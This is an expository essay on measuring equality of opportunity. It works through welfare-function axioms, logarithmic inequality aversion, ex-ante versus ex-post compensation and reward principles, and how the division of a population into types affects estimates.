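Anonymity is probably the easiest axiom to question. Suppose half the population has rich parents and half has poor parents. In one society, all the children of rich parents earn $2 and all the children of poor parents earn $1. In the other, these incomes are reversed. Anonymity implies that the two societies are equally good.

If each pattern continues for generations, the same families stay poor in the first society, while families take turns being poor in the second. Many people would prefer the second. Wienand and colleagues acknowledge that this egalitarian view is plausible, but reply that they are evaluating individuals' opportunities rather than how families fare over generations.

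This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the objection doesn't depend on dynasties. In the first society, a child of poor parents has a poor childhood and then a low income. In the second, she at least has a good income after a poor childhood, while the children of the rich have a low income after a rich childhood. If childhood counts as part of a person's life, individual lives are more equal in the second society.

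The planner could fix this by measuring prospects over whole lives, including childhood. The two types would then have different prospects in the first society and more similar ones in the second, so anonymity would no longer require her to treat the societies as equal. But if she measures only adult income, the axiom excludes something that matters.

### Why utility has to be logarithmic

So far the logarithm has been only an example, but Wienand and colleagues prove that if θ is positive, two further axioms require the planner to use it. One is that more income is better. The other is scale invariance, which means that multiplying every income by the same number doesn't change the ranking of two societies.

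With utility functions other than the logarithm, the planner's ranking of societies can depend on the unit of income. Suppose she uses income itself as utility and sets θ at 1. She compares a society where half the people are certain of $1 and half are certain of $3 with one where everyone is certain of $1.80. The first is worth 1.57 and the second 1.80, so she prefers the equal society. If she measures incomes in units of $10 instead, the values are 0.195 and 0.180, and she prefers the unequal one. Logarithms avoid this problem because multiplying every income by the same number adds the same amount to every type's utility, which doesn't change how the exponential formula ranks societies.

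The planner could also avoid the problem by multiplying θ by ten when she changes the units, so the example doesn't show that she is irrational. But scale invariance also applies when people's real incomes change, and then it is a substantial moral claim. Suppose there are two equally large types, one certain of $500 and the other of $1,000. With logarithmic utility and θ = 2, the planner would be equally happy if everyone had about $632. If the types have $50,000 and $100,000 instead, she would be equally happy if everyone had about $63,200. In both cases she would give up the same proportion of average income for equality. Someone else might think unequal opportunity is much more urgent when the worst-off type is close to starvation.

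*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) considers letting inequality aversion depend on how well off society is overall. It uses examples from medical triage, such as a hospital with one ventilator and two patients, one of whom has a better chance of surviving. Under crisis rules, doctors are supposed to consider the whole community rather than individual patients. This approach is circular because the level of welfare determines which criterion applies, but we need a criterion to calculate that level. In some cases, following either of two criteria leads to a situation in which that criterion does not apply. A constant θ avoids this circularity, which is a practical advantage but not a moral argument.

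Because of the logarithm, anyone who objects to inequality between types must also take a particular view of inequality among people of the same type, who have equal opportunities. This is odd, because the two questions seem separate. For example, a supporter of utilitarian reward wants to value each type by its average income. Under these axioms she can do so only if θ is zero, which means that she can't object to inequality between types either.

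### Separate parameters for inequality between and within groups

Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, count inequality within groups, partly because it may come from unrecorded circumstances, but give more importance to inequality between groups.

The main axiom compares two harmful transfers. Suppose one group is richer than another at every rank. Taking $100 from a low earner in the richer group and giving it to a high earner in the same group makes society worse. Taking the $100 instead from the person at the low earner's rank in the poorer group, and giving it to the same high earner, is worse still because it also increases inequality between the groups.

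In the simplest version of their approach, we first find an equivalent income g for each group and then combine these incomes. For n groups of m people each,

g = [(1/m) Σ x^(1−ω)]^(1/(1−ω)) and W = [(1/n) Σ g^(1−β)]^(1/(1−β)),

where x is a person's income, the sum for g covers the people in a group, and the sum for W covers the groups. The parameter ω measures aversion to inequality within groups, and β measures aversion to inequality between them. Fleurbaey and colleagues require β to be at least as large as ω. If both are zero, W is average income. If they are equal and positive, the groups no longer matter and W penalises all inequality in the same way.

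When groups are equally large, this formula includes several of the others as special cases. Setting ω to zero and letting β grow without limit gives Van de gaer's rule. Setting ω to 1 and β to 1 + θ gives Wienand and colleagues' formula with logarithmic utility, expressed as a certain income. So their θ measures how much more the planner minds inequality between groups than within them.

The comparison also shows that the logarithm depends on the stronger independence axiom, under which adding the same utility to every type never changes the ranking. Fleurbaey and colleagues' formula generally violates this axiom, but it is scale invariant for every ω and β, and it can use average incomes within types while allowing any degree of aversion to inequality between types. Someone who finds the logarithm too restrictive can therefore give up the independence axiom and keep scale invariance, but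 this adds a second parameter for people to disagree about.

People who mind inequality within countries more than inequality between them might want β to be smaller than ω, but *Unequal inequality aversion within and among countries and generations* finds that this preference is difficult to express in a welfare function. An extreme case suggests why. Suppose that β = 0 and ω = 2, that both people in one country have $10,000, and that the two people in another have $20,000 and $60,000. Taking $1,000 from someone with $10,000 and giving it to the person with $20,000 raises W, because the gain from reducing inequality in the rich country exceeds the loss in the poor one, yet few people who care about inequality would want this transfer.

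Fleurbaey and colleagues assume that groups are equally large. When they aren't, one option they suggest is to rescale each group to the same number of people while keeping its income distribution. In the rich/poor example, this gives the 20 people with rich parents as much total weight as the 80 with poor parents. With ω = 1 and β = 3, the society is then worth $1.52, compared with $1.39 under Wienand and colleagues' formula at θ = 2. An evaluator who dislikes inequality would value the society at more than its average income of $1.50, so rescaling is a poor solution when the groups are meant to represent the people in them.

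### A geometric test with equal weights

Andreoli and colleagues also give every group the same weight. They ask when one society is at least as good as another for every evaluator who uses equal weights, whatever her utilities and concave function, so they don't have to choose a particular formula. Since they can't check every possible function one by one, they devised a geometric test.

We can draw the test for two incomes, $1 and $2. Each group's prospect is an arrow that starts at zero. Its horizontal length is the chance of $1 and its vertical length is the chance of $2. We then mark every point we can reach by adding some fraction of each arrow, from none to all of it. These points form a shape called a zonotope.

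In society A, one arrow points straight up and the other straight to the right, so the zonotope is a square. In society B, both arrows point in the same diagonal direction, so the zonotope is a line from one corner of the square to the opposite corner. Making prospects more alike shrinks the zonotope. Here the line fits inside the square, so all these evaluators judge society B to be at least as good as society A.

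This version of the test works only if the two societies have the same average prospect, and it doesn't use the fact that $2 is better than $1. When some outcomes are better than others, Andreoli and colleagues enlarge each shape by adding every shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one. All the evaluators judge a society at least as good as another exactly when its enlarged shape fits inside the other's. This second test reflects both how good and how unequal prospects are, so levelling down doesn't count as an improvement.

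The test can be hard to apply with three or more groups, but it is simple if we can rank the groups in each society from worst to best by first-order dominance. We compare the two societies' worst-off groups, then the average prospect of the two worst-off groups in each, and so on until we have included every group. If one society does at least as well at every step, it passes the test.

In the rich/poor example, the worst-off group has a 40% chance of $2 in the original society and a 50% chance in the equalised society, so the equalised society does better at the first step. But the simple average of the two groups' chances is 65% in the original society and 50% in the equalised one, so the test doesn't rank the equalised society above the original. Andreoli and colleagues mention a rule by Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani that multiplies the groups' chances of success together. It is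 compatible with the test and ranks the original society higher, since 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The equal weights cause this, not the geometry. If we treat each of the 100 people as a separate group with their type's prospect, the equalised society passes the same test. Andreoli and colleagues nevertheless keep the equal weights in the published version.

### How far are these measures still welfarist?

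Welfarists judge a society only by how well off its people are. Utilitarians do this by adding up everyone's well-being. Prioritarians, who think a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, apply a concave function to each person's well-being before adding. The formulas in this section look very similar but use types in place of people.

Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021), in *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, ask whether the two approaches are compatible. They classify prioritarianism as welfarist and equality of opportunity as non-welfarist, because the latter also requires information about why people are well or badly off. They find that the conflict comes mainly from two prioritarian principles:

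- **Anonymity between people:** rearranging levels of well-being among individuals makes no difference.
- **The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle:** moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, makes society better.

In both the original and equalised societies, 50 people earn $1 and 50 earn $2, so someone who accepts anonymity between people must consider the two societies equally good and cannot prefer the equalised one. Wienand and colleagues' anonymity axiom is much weaker, because it requires only that welfare stay the same when equally large types exchange their whole prospects.

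The conflict over transfers is more troubling. Consider a person with rich parents who earns $1 and a person with poor parents who earns $2. At θ = 2, a small gain in utility counts twice as much for the person with poor parents, but an extra cent gives that person half as much utility because they earn twice as much. These effects cancel out, so the planner is indifferent to a tiny transfer between them. At any higher θ, she would take a cent from the person with $1 and give it to the person with $2.

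A prioritarian who cares about outcomes would object that this makes a poor person poorer to help someone with twice her income. The planner could answer that she is improving the prospect of a disadvantaged type, and that the person with $1 had a good chance of doing better. But this answer holds only if that chance really was good. The planner would do better to help people who earn $1 and have poor parents, but a policy can't always reach them.

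Brunori and colleagues show that we can reconcile the two approaches by restricting when anonymity and the transfer principle apply and by strengthening another axiom, separability. They consider six versions of equality of opportunity, and the restrictions depend on which one we accept. Wienand and colleagues' formula already works this way, since exchanging two people's incomes leaves V unchanged if they are of the same type but generally changes it if they are not.

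The formula therefore combines well-being much as welfarism does, but it applies to the prospects of types rather than the well-being of individuals. If θ is zero, the planner is a utilitarian and types don't matter. If every person is a separate type, each prospect is what that person earned, and the planner is a prioritarian about outcomes. She needs to know who belongs to which type only between these extremes. Wienand and colleagues note that the economist Gabriel Carroll has also studied when welfarism and equality of opportunity coincide in problems of allocating resources.

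The choice of types can matter as much as the choice of θ. In the rich/poor example with θ = 2, the society is worth $1.39 if there are two types and $1.26 if each person is treated as a separate type. The $1.26 is lower than the $1.32 the society is worth to a planner who cares only about the worse-off of the two original types.

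## Why do the ex-ante and ex-post views rank societies differently?

The formulas in the previous section all assign a value to each type's prospect and then compare types. An ex-post evaluator instead compares people of different types who made the same effort. If one type does worse at low effort and better at high effort, the ex-post evaluator sees two unfair gaps, while an ex-ante evaluator may think they cancel out. Both evaluators want to remove inequalities due to circumstances, but they often disagree about which reforms to approve.

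### Two ways to state the compensation principle

Fleurbaey and Peragine assume that a person's outcome depends on her circumstances, her effort and the resources the government gives her or takes from her. They define two versions of the compensation principle, each of which applies to reforms that affect only two groups of people:

- **Ex-post compensation:** if two groups made the same effort in different circumstances, it is an improvement when the better-off group loses and the worse-off group gains, as long as they don't change places.
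- **Ex-ante compensation:** if one type has better circumstances than another, and all its members receive more resources than any member of the other, it is an improvement when some members of the favoured type lose and some members of the other type gain, however hard any of them worked.

They also define a strong ex-ante principle, which applies whenever one type has better outcomes than another at every level of effort, even if the favoured type owes its lead to government help rather than to its circumstances.

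Suppose people with rich parents earn more than people with poor parents at every level of effort. Under the strong ex-ante principle, it is an improvement to take money from a lazy person with rich parents and give it to a hard-working person with poor parents. The ex-post principle doesn't apply to this transfer, because the two people put in different amounts of effort.

The two views can agree about a society with perfectly equal opportunity. If we measure effort by rank and every type has the same income distribution, there is no inequality of opportunity on either view. Ramos and Van de gaer add that full ex-post equality implies full ex-ante equality whenever effort has the same distribution in every type. The two views conflict over how to rank societies that fall short of perfectly equal opportunity, as all real ones presumably do.

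### Averaging first or comparing first

Suppose half of each type make low effort and half make high effort, and a government can choose between two policies. The table shows the resulting incomes in thousands of dollars.

| | Low effort | High effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X, type 1 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| Policy X, type 2 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Policy Y, both types | 12 | 26 | 19 |

Van de gaer's rule averages first and then takes the minimum, which gives policy X a score of 20 and policy Y a score of 19, so it ranks X higher.

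Roemer's rule reverses the two steps. We find the lowest income at each level of effort and then average these incomes. Under policy X, the lowest incomes are 5 and 25, which average 15. Under policy Y, they are 12 and 26, which average 19, so Roemer's rule favours Y. Ramos and Van de gaer explain that Roemer averages over all levels of effort because he thinks picking one as the standard would be arbitrary.

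If x(t, e) is the income of people of type t who make effort e, the two rules are

Van de gaer: the minimum over t of [the average over e of x(t, e)],

Roemer: the average over e of [the minimum over t of x(t, e)].

When effort has the same distribution in every type, Roemer's score can't be higher than Van de gaer's. At each level of effort, the lowest income is no higher than any type's income, so the average of these lowest incomes can't exceed any type's average.

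Policy X involves no inequality of opportunity if types are judged by their average incomes. But a person of type 1 who makes a low effort earns a third as much as a person of type 2 who makes the same effort, and an ex-post evaluator would say that the high incomes of hard workers of her type do not compensate her for this. An ex-ante evaluator could reply that she could have worked hard and earned $35,000, more than anyone of type 2 can earn.

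The ex-ante evaluator can also object that Roemer's rule scores policy X as if someone could earn $5,000 with low effort or $25,000 with high effort, when neither type faces those options. But Roemer is asking how badly people do compared with others who tried equally hard, so it doesn't matter that the worst-off people at different levels of effort belong to different types. The objection would be decisive if he were trying to value people's options.

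Valuing prospects more cautiously than by their averages can remove the disagreement in this example, but not in general. If an ex-ante evaluator values incomes by their square roots, type 1's prospect under policy X is worth about $16,600, compared with $18,300 for the common prospect under policy Y. If she also ranks policies by their worst-off type, she agrees with Roemer that Y is better.

### Four types and two transfers

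The compensation principles can conflict even when nobody has to put a value on a prospect. Ramos and Van de gaer show this with four types and two levels of effort, and the example below has the same structure. Incomes are in thousands of dollars, and all eight groups are the same size.

| Type | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, rising to 20.3 | 30 |
| B | 21 | 31, falling to 30.7 |
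| C | 10 | 40, rising to 40.3 |
| D | 11, falling to 10.7 | 41 |

The reform takes $300 from each hard worker of type B and gives it to someone of type A who made a low effort. B is ahead of A at both levels of effort, before and after the reform, so this transfer is an improvement under the strong ex-ante principle. The reform also takes $300 from each person of type D who made a low effort and gives it to a hard worker of type C. D is ahead of C at both levels of effort, so this transfer is also an improvement under that principle.

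The ex-post principle compares people who made the same effort. Among those who made a low effort, A was already ahead of D, and the reform makes A richer and D poorer. Among those who made a high effort, C gains and B loses. In both pairs the gap grows from $9,000 to $9,600. By this principle, both changes make society worse, so anyone who accepts both the ex-ante and ex-post principles would have to say that the reform makes society both better and worse.

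The contradiction arises because the order of the types changes with effort. A and B do better than C and D at low effort and worse at high effort. If the four types had the same order at both levels, we couldn't build an example like this.

Fleurbaey showed in a 2008 book that the strong ex-ante principle conflicts with the ex-post one. Fleurbaey and Peragine's Proposition 1 proves that no way of ranking societies satisfies both ex-post compensation and the weaker version of ex-ante compensation. The conflict therefore can't be blamed solely on the strong principle, which can count a type as advantaged merely because the government treats it generously.

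The proof uses the same pattern of transfers. Suppose government grants matter more for people who make little effort, while family background matters more for people who work hard. Types A and B have large grants and poor backgrounds, and types C and D have small grants and good backgrounds. B has a slightly larger grant and a slightly better background than A, and D is slightly ahead of C in both ways, so B is clearly better placed than A, and D than C. But A and B still do better than C and D at low effort and worse at high effort, so the two transfers lead to the same contradiction.

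Even so, a supporter of the ex-ante view might not accept both transfers. The transfer between D and C takes $300 from people who earn $11,000 and gives it to people who earn $40,000, because the poorer group belongs to a type with slightly better prospects. With logarithmic utility, the social planner of the previous section would reject this transfer unless θ exceeded about 26, which is an extremely high aversion to inequality of opportunity.

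Fleurbaey and Peragine point out that the conflict would remain if both principles applied only when one group's loss equals the other's gain. The transfers in the table meet this condition, but that doesn't help the people with $11,000. Proposition 1 therefore shows that two simple principles conflict, but does not settle whether every reasonable ex-ante evaluator accepts the ex-ante one. Evaluators who reject it can still disagree with the ex-post view about how incomes should vary within a type.

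### What happens when we add a reward principle

Under Fleurbaey and Peragine's version of liberal reward, reducing a difference between the grants or taxes of two people of the same type is an improvement. If two women have the same background, the one who works harder shouldn't pay more tax for that reason.

Liberal reward has a lot in common with arguments about incentives, but it would apply even if the government knew exactly how hard everyone worked. A government worries about incentives partly because it can't observe effort, so it has to avoid giving people reasons to work less.

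Ex-post compensation often requires the government to treat members of a type differently. Take the pre-tax incomes from an example by Ramos and Van de gaer, in which type 1 earns 5 with a low effort and 30 with a high one, while type 2 earns 10 and 20. If all four groups are the same size, three possible policies have these results, in thousands of dollars:

| Policy | Type 1, low effort | Type 1, high effort | Type 2, low effort | Type 2, high effort | Van de gaer's score | Roemer's score |
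|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 5 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 |
| One payment per type | 3.75 | 28.75 | 11.25 | 21.25 | 16.25 | 12.5 |
| Equal income for equal effort | 7.5 | 25 | 7.5 | 25 | 16.25 | 16.25 |

Under the second policy, each member of type 1 pays $1,250 and each member of type 2 receives $1,250. This satisfies liberal reward and makes the two averages equal, but it widens the gap at low effort from $5,000 to $7,500. Roemer's score doesn't improve, because the loss to the lowest earners at low effort cancels the gain to the lowest earners at high effort.

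To close both gaps, the government has to give $2,500 to each low-effort member of type 1 and take $5,000 from each high-effort member. In type 2 it has to take $2,500 from each low-effort member and give $5,000 to each high-effort member. Liberal reward rules this out because it requires the same payment for everyone in a type. Such a payment could close both gaps only if type 1's lead were equally large at each level of effort.

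Roemer wouldn't give up ex-post compensation for this reason, because he rejects liberal reward. Ramos and Van de gaer report his objection that liberal reward allows the government to correct for circumstances but otherwise leaves existing property rights alone. Those rights partly determine how much people earn for their efforts, and he sees no reason to treat them as the standard of fairness.

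Ex-post compensation conflicts with utilitarian reward as well as with liberal reward. Suppose there is no redistribution at first, and a reform then changes type 1's incomes to 6 and 28 and type 2's to 9 and 21. The gap at low effort falls from 5 to 3 and the gap at high effort from 10 to 7, so an ex-post evaluator approves. But type 1's average falls and type 2's stays the same, so a supporter of utilitarian reward must disapprove.

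An evaluator who dislikes inequality within types can also disagree with the ex-post view. Ramos and Van de gaer imagine one type with incomes of 10 at low effort and 40 at high effort, and another with incomes of 20 and 30. Suppose the second type's incomes change to 19 and 31 while the first type's stay the same. The gap between the types shrinks at both levels of effort, so the change counts as an improvement under their version of ex-post compensation. But the evaluator would consider it worse, because the second type's incomes are more unequal and their average hasn't changed.

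The planner with logarithmic utility must oppose this change whatever her θ, because one type's prospect gets worse and the other's stays the same. The ex-post view seems harder to defend here, because it supports taking income from the poorer half of the second type and raising the incomes of the richer half, just to make the type's incomes resemble those of a more unequal type.

### How little reward is still too much?

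Fleurbaey and Peragine also look for a reward principle so weak that nearly everyone could accept it. Suppose two people of the same type receive different amounts from the government. Minimal reward says that there must be some sacrifice by the person who receives more, however small, that would be worth making if the other person gained enough. For instance, it might be worth taking $1 from someone with a $5,000 grant if a neighbour with the same background and a $1,000 grant could gain $10,000. (The principle ranks outcomes and says nothing about where the extra money would come from.)

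Both liberal and utilitarian reward imply this principle. Only evaluators who give one person absolute priority over another reject it. One such evaluator would never take a dollar from the person with the lower income, no matter how much the other person gained.

Proposition 2 shows that even minimal reward is incompatible with ex-post compensation. We can see why by returning to the types with pre-tax incomes of (5, 30) and (10, 20). Type 1 is behind at low effort and type 2 at high effort. If the government gives $1,000 to each person in those two groups, the incomes become (6, 30) and (10, 21).

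Minimal reward implies that a small enough cut to the grants of type 1's low-effort members is worthwhile if type 1's hard workers gain enough, and that a small enough cut to the grants of type 2's hard workers is worthwhile if type 2's low-effort members gain enough. Making both changes therefore improves society according to minimal reward. But at each level of effort, the group that loses was already behind the group that gains. Both gaps grow, so ex-post compensation implies that the same changes make society worse.

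Proposition 2 depends heavily on how strict the ex-post principle is. By that principle, a society gets worse when someone who is behind loses $1, even if someone who is ahead gains $10,000. Fleurbaey and Peragine acknowledge that the proposition no longer holds if the principle applies only when the loss and the gain are equal. In that case, an ordinary welfare function that is moderately averse to income inequality and ignores types satisfies both principles. Proposition 1 doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence of a deep conflict between the two views.

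### Why compensation and reward fit together ex ante

Reward principles concern differences between people of the same type, while ex-post compensation concerns differences between people who made the same effort. A change can look good by one standard and bad by the other. An ex-ante evaluator avoids this problem because she can use the same measure of opportunity between and within types.

Fleurbaey and Peragine show how this works for two reward principles. One is utilitarian reward, which measures a type by its average outcome. A reform that affects only two groups is then an improvement if it raises the lower of their types' averages. This rule is a form of compensation if the groups belong to different types, and is just utilitarian reward if they belong to the same type, because there is then only one average to raise.

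To apply liberal reward, one can measure a person's opportunities by the outcomes she would have at each level of effort if she kept the resources she receives now. People of the same type then have unequal opportunities only if they receive different resources, so equalising their opportunities means equalising their grants and taxes. This measure is a little artificial, because a woman who receives a grant for low earners might have lost it if she had worked harder.

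Economists have long known that compensation and reward can conflict. Fleurbaey and Peragine conclude that this conflict is part of the broader one between ex-ante and ex-post views, because it disappears once we judge compensation ex ante too. An ex-ante evaluator still has to choose a reward principle, because liberal and utilitarian reward can imply opposite judgments of a transfer within a type.

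### Is ex-ante compensation a trap?

Fleurbaey and Peragine show that the two forms of compensation conflict, and they side with the ex-post one. They say that people who write about equality of opportunity generally consider it achieved only when everyone who makes the same effort has equal success. They suspect that ex-ante compensation is "a misleading principle" because someone with this ideal could easily mistake it for another way of expressing the same ideal. In a 2009 version of the paper, they called it "a potential trap". They think anyone who uses the idea of equality of opportunity should know about the conflict, but they don't think it makes the idea incoherent.

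The warning is fair to people who start from the ideal of equal success for equal effort. But someone could start from the idea that society owes people equally good options or equally good chances in life. She may think policy X is fair without necessarily mistaking what her ideal implies, because she may believe that a type with worse rewards for low effort and better rewards for high effort has no complaint overall. Ramos and Van de gaer say that the ex-ante approach is interesting in itself to anyone who thinks we should measure opportunity by the options people face.

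They also give two practical reasons for using the ex-ante view. It doesn't require a measure of effort, and it can apply to people who haven't yet had the chance to make an effort. An education minister can ask whether five-year-olds from different backgrounds have equally good prospects before anyone knows which of them will work equally hard.

Not having to measure effort is a smaller advantage for the ex-ante view than it seems. If we accept Roemer's measure of effort, a person's income rank within their type, we can calculate the lowest income at each rank from the types' income distributions, so his rule needs the same data as Van de gaer's. If we reject that measure, the ex-ante evaluator also needs to know something about effort, since otherwise she can't tell whether incomes differ because effort differs or because the same effort is paid differently.

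Another reply is that the ex-ante view allows rewards for effort, which seem important in a theory that holds people responsible for it. An ex-post evaluator could answer that she rewards effort too. In the tax example, her preferred policy gives hard workers $25,000 and everyone else $7,500. She objects only to rewards that depend on a person's type, and she might add that type 1's hard workers earned $30,000 before tax partly because of their circumstances.

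That seems a good answer to the charge that the ex-post evaluator ignores effort, but it leaves open how large the gap between $25,000 and $7,500 should be. If everyone earned $16,250 regardless of effort, people who made the same effort would still have equal incomes. She needs a further principle to explain what is wrong with that, and the usual reward principles conflict with her view of compensation.

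### Attempts to reconcile the two views

Erwin Ooghe, Erik Schokkaert and Dirk Van de gaer came close to identifying the conflict in 2007. According to Fleurbaey and Peragine, they derived from axioms the rule that takes the minimum of the averages, the rule that takes the average of the minimums, and more general versions of each. Their discussion implied that the strong ex-ante principle conflicts with the ex-post one, but they concentrated on characterising the rules rather than proving the principles incompatible.

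*Ex Post Inequality of Opportunity Comparisons* (Fleurbaey, Peragine and Ramos, 2017) develops ex-post criteria that account for how circumstances and effort interact, and uses them to study Germany in the 2000s. It derives most of these criteria from properties that look ex-ante but aren't. This gives some support to the idea that people can easily confuse the two views, since even economists studying formal axioms can't always tell from an axiom's appearance which view it belongs to.

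Another approach keeps ex-post compensation and weakens liberal reward. In *Les théories de l’égalité des opportunités de Fleurbaey et de Roemer*, Trannoy proposes "reward on average", a principle compatible with ex-post compensation under quite general conditions. One principle of this kind would allow taxes to differ among people of the same type but require the average tax to be the same at every level of effort.

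The policy of equal income for equal effort would satisfy that requirement. At low effort, type 1 receives $2,500 per person and type 2 pays $2,500. At high effort, type 1 pays $5,000 and type 2 receives $5,000. The average tax is therefore zero at each effort level. The policy doesn't redistribute between hard workers and others overall, so it would rule out giving everyone $16,250. This partly supplies the principle that the ex-post evaluator was missing. But supporters of liberal reward would still object that a hard worker of type 1 pays $5,000 while a neighbour from the same background who works less receives $2,500.

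*Separable utility and taste-independence* (Matsui, 2021) tries to remove the conflict by restricting the preferences people can have in its model. A person's wage is her circumstance, while she is responsible for her taste for work and how many hours she works. Matsui measures how well off people are by their utility rather than their income, and assumes that people with the same wage and government transfer are equally well off whatever their tastes. Someone who dislikes work earns less but has more free time.

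If this assumption holds, everyone of the same type has the same utility, so one type can't be ahead of another at low effort and behind it at high effort. This removes the source of disagreement between the two views. But the assumption also rules out inequality of utility within a type, so a principle about such inequality has nothing to apply to.

It is also a strong assumption. Matsui argues that it holds whenever consumption and work contribute to utility separately, but this seems to be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a person who works ℓ hours at wage w has utility wkℓ − (kℓ)², where k represents her taste for work. If w = 1, someone with k = 1 does best by working 0.5 hours and someone with k = 2 by working 0.25 hours, and both reach a utility of 0.25. But they also earn the same income, so k makes an hour of work more productive as well as more unpleasant.

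If k affected only how unpleasant work is, utility might be wℓ − kℓ², where consumption and work still contribute separately. The person with k = 1 would again reach 0.25, but the person with k = 2 would reach only 0.125. People who dislike work more would be worse off at the same wage, and the conflict could return. Matsui accepts that the assumption is unsuitable for people whose illness or disability makes work harder without lowering their wage.

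## How finely should the population be divided into types?

The ex-ante and ex-post views both start from a population that someone has already sorted into types, but every person belongs to many groups. For example, a woman might have poor parents, a childhood in the countryside and asthma. People with poor parents have one income distribution, those who also grew up in the countryside have another, and those who also have asthma may have a third. If her prospect is the income distribution of her group, she seems to have several prospects at once.

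Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. It arises whenever we use frequencies to judge a single case. A doctor, for example, has to decide whether a patient's chance of recovery is the recovery rate for everyone with the disease or only for those of the patient's age. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which we have reliable statistics. That is sensible for a doctor, but it means a person's prospect can change when the government runs a bigger survey.

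How much income inequality counts as inequality of opportunity depends heavily on how finely we divide the population. None of it counts if we put everyone in one type, and all of it counts if we make each person a separate type. Wienand and colleagues' welfare formula works for any partition, so we can't use it to choose one.

### What happens when we split a type

Suppose that half of the 80 people with poor parents in the rich/poor example grew up in cities and half in the countryside. Of the 40 from cities, 28 earn $2, a chance of 0.7. Of the 40 from the countryside, only 4 earn $2, a chance of 0.1. The average chance is still 0.4, and nobody's income has changed. The table shows how the same society scores under four partitions.

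| Partition | Welfare at θ = 2 | Matching certain income | Average income of the worst-off type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one type | 0.347 | $1.41 | $1.50 |
| Rich parents, poor parents | 0.330 | $1.39 | $1.40 |
| Rich parents, poor city parents, poor rural parents | 0.292 | $1.34 | $1.10 |
| Each person a separate type | 0.235 | $1.26 | $1.00 |

Splitting the poor type lowers welfare from 0.330 to 0.292. It has a larger effect on Van de gaer's rule, which now gives $1.10 because it depends only on the rural type.

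The formula adds up exp(−θU) over the whole population, and a larger sum means lower welfare. When we treat people with poor parents as one type, each of them contributes 0.574. After the split, each person from a city contributes 0.379 and each person from the countryside 0.871, for an average of 0.625. The sum rises because the function is curved, so the worse prospects in the countryside raise it more than the better prospects in the city lower it. If both halves had a 40% chance of $2, everyone would still contribute 0.574 and the sum would stay the same.

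Wienand and colleagues take this last property as an axiom, which they call invariance to type-split. Their formula goes a little further than the axiom, because a split changes welfare only if the subgroups differ in expected utility. With logarithmic utility, separating people who are certain of $20,000 from people with an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000 wouldn't change welfare.

Splitting a type can lower measured welfare or leave it the same, but never raise it. It can also change whether a reform appears to raise welfare. Suppose a reform raises the number of $2 earners from poor city families from 28 to 32 and lowers the number from poor rural families from 4 to 1. An evaluator who treats everyone with poor parents as one type sees the total rise from 32 to 33, and at θ = 2 she finds that welfare rises from 0.330 to 0.338. An evaluator who separates city from countryside finds that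 welfare falls from 0.292 to 0.276.

The example also shows that a group's distribution can misrepresent its members' prospects. In *Inherited Inequality, Meritocracy, and the Purpose of Economic Growth*, Ferreira and Brunori (2025) assume that the incomes we observe in a type closely approximate the probabilities its members face. Here that assumption fails for all 80 people with poor parents. Some have a 70% chance and the others a 10% chance, so nobody has a 40% chance. The 40% figure still works as an estimate for someone if we know only that their parents are poor, but it would be odd to tell a rural child that she has a 40% chance. The 10% might also be an average over groups we haven't distinguished.

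### Why economists speak of lower bounds

Economists can only sort people by what their data record. If a survey covers parents' income but not where people grew up, people raised in cities and in rural areas whose parents had similar incomes end up in one type, and the gap between them looks like a difference in effort. As Ramos and Van de gaer explain, the outcomes of an observed type are a weighted average of those of the true types within it, and averaging removes the differences between the true types. Economists therefore usually call their estimates of inequality of opportunity lower bounds. By the same reasoning, their estimates of welfare are upper bounds.

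Better data can reduce the problem. Roemer recommends including as many circumstances as we can measure, and reports that Sweden's population registry allows over a thousand types with meaningful income distributions. But hardly any other country has data this good. Brunori (2016), in *How to Measure Inequality of Opportunity*, warns that a very poor country might seem to have little inequality of opportunity only because its surveys record so few circumstances.

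According to Brunori, if we compare the average incomes of types, missing circumstances bias the estimate of inequality of opportunity downwards, so it is a lower bound whether or not we can observe effort. If we compare people who made the same effort, as an ex-post evaluator does, the estimate is sure to be a lower bound only if we observe effort fully. Otherwise we may assign people the wrong level of effort, which can bias the estimate in either direction.

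Neither kind of estimate is a lower bound if we count a choice as a circumstance. Adults often choose where they live, sometimes moving a long way for a better job. If we sort people by where they live now instead of where they were born, which nobody chooses, we may count the rewards of moving as inequality of opportunity.

Ramos and Van de gaer mention another exception, in which adding a circumstance lowers the estimate. Suppose people from poor families earn less for the same hours but tend to work longer. An evaluator who treats hours as effort compares people who work the same hours and finds a large gap. If she treats hours as a circumstance too, the long hours partly offset the low pay and the gap shrinks. This can't happen when we compare types' average incomes, since the averages already include the effect of the longer hours.

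Brunori, Peragine and Serlenga (2018) showed in *Upward and Downward Bias When Measuring Inequality of Opportunity* that small samples can make ex-ante estimates too high. Brunori had written in his 2016 guide that this could happen only if researchers included choices among the circumstances. Suppose that circumstances have no effect on income and we divide a sample into many types of ten people each. Some types will have higher average incomes than others by luck, and a measure of inequality counts every difference, whichever type is ahead. About a tenth of the variance in incomes will therefore seem to be due to circumstances.

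Invariance to type-split therefore offers less protection in practice than it seems to. Dividing people by the first letter of their surname, for example, would raise measured inequality of opportunity, because average incomes would differ slightly between letters in any real sample. The axiom ensures that the division makes no difference only when every letter has the same prospects.

Dividing a population very finely leaves many types with few people or none. Ferreira and Brunori use a British survey that records sex, country of birth, ethnicity, and the education and occupation of both parents. These answers can be combined in 400,000 ways, but the survey has fewer than 11,000 usable respondents in any year, so at least 97% of the possible types would be empty. A coarse division can also produce very small types. In Brunori's guide, a division of another British sample into 16 types includes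 one with only four men, whose highly educated parents worked in elementary occupations. This type has the second-lowest average income. If it had the lowest, the whole country's evaluation under Van de gaer's rule would have depended on those four men's incomes.

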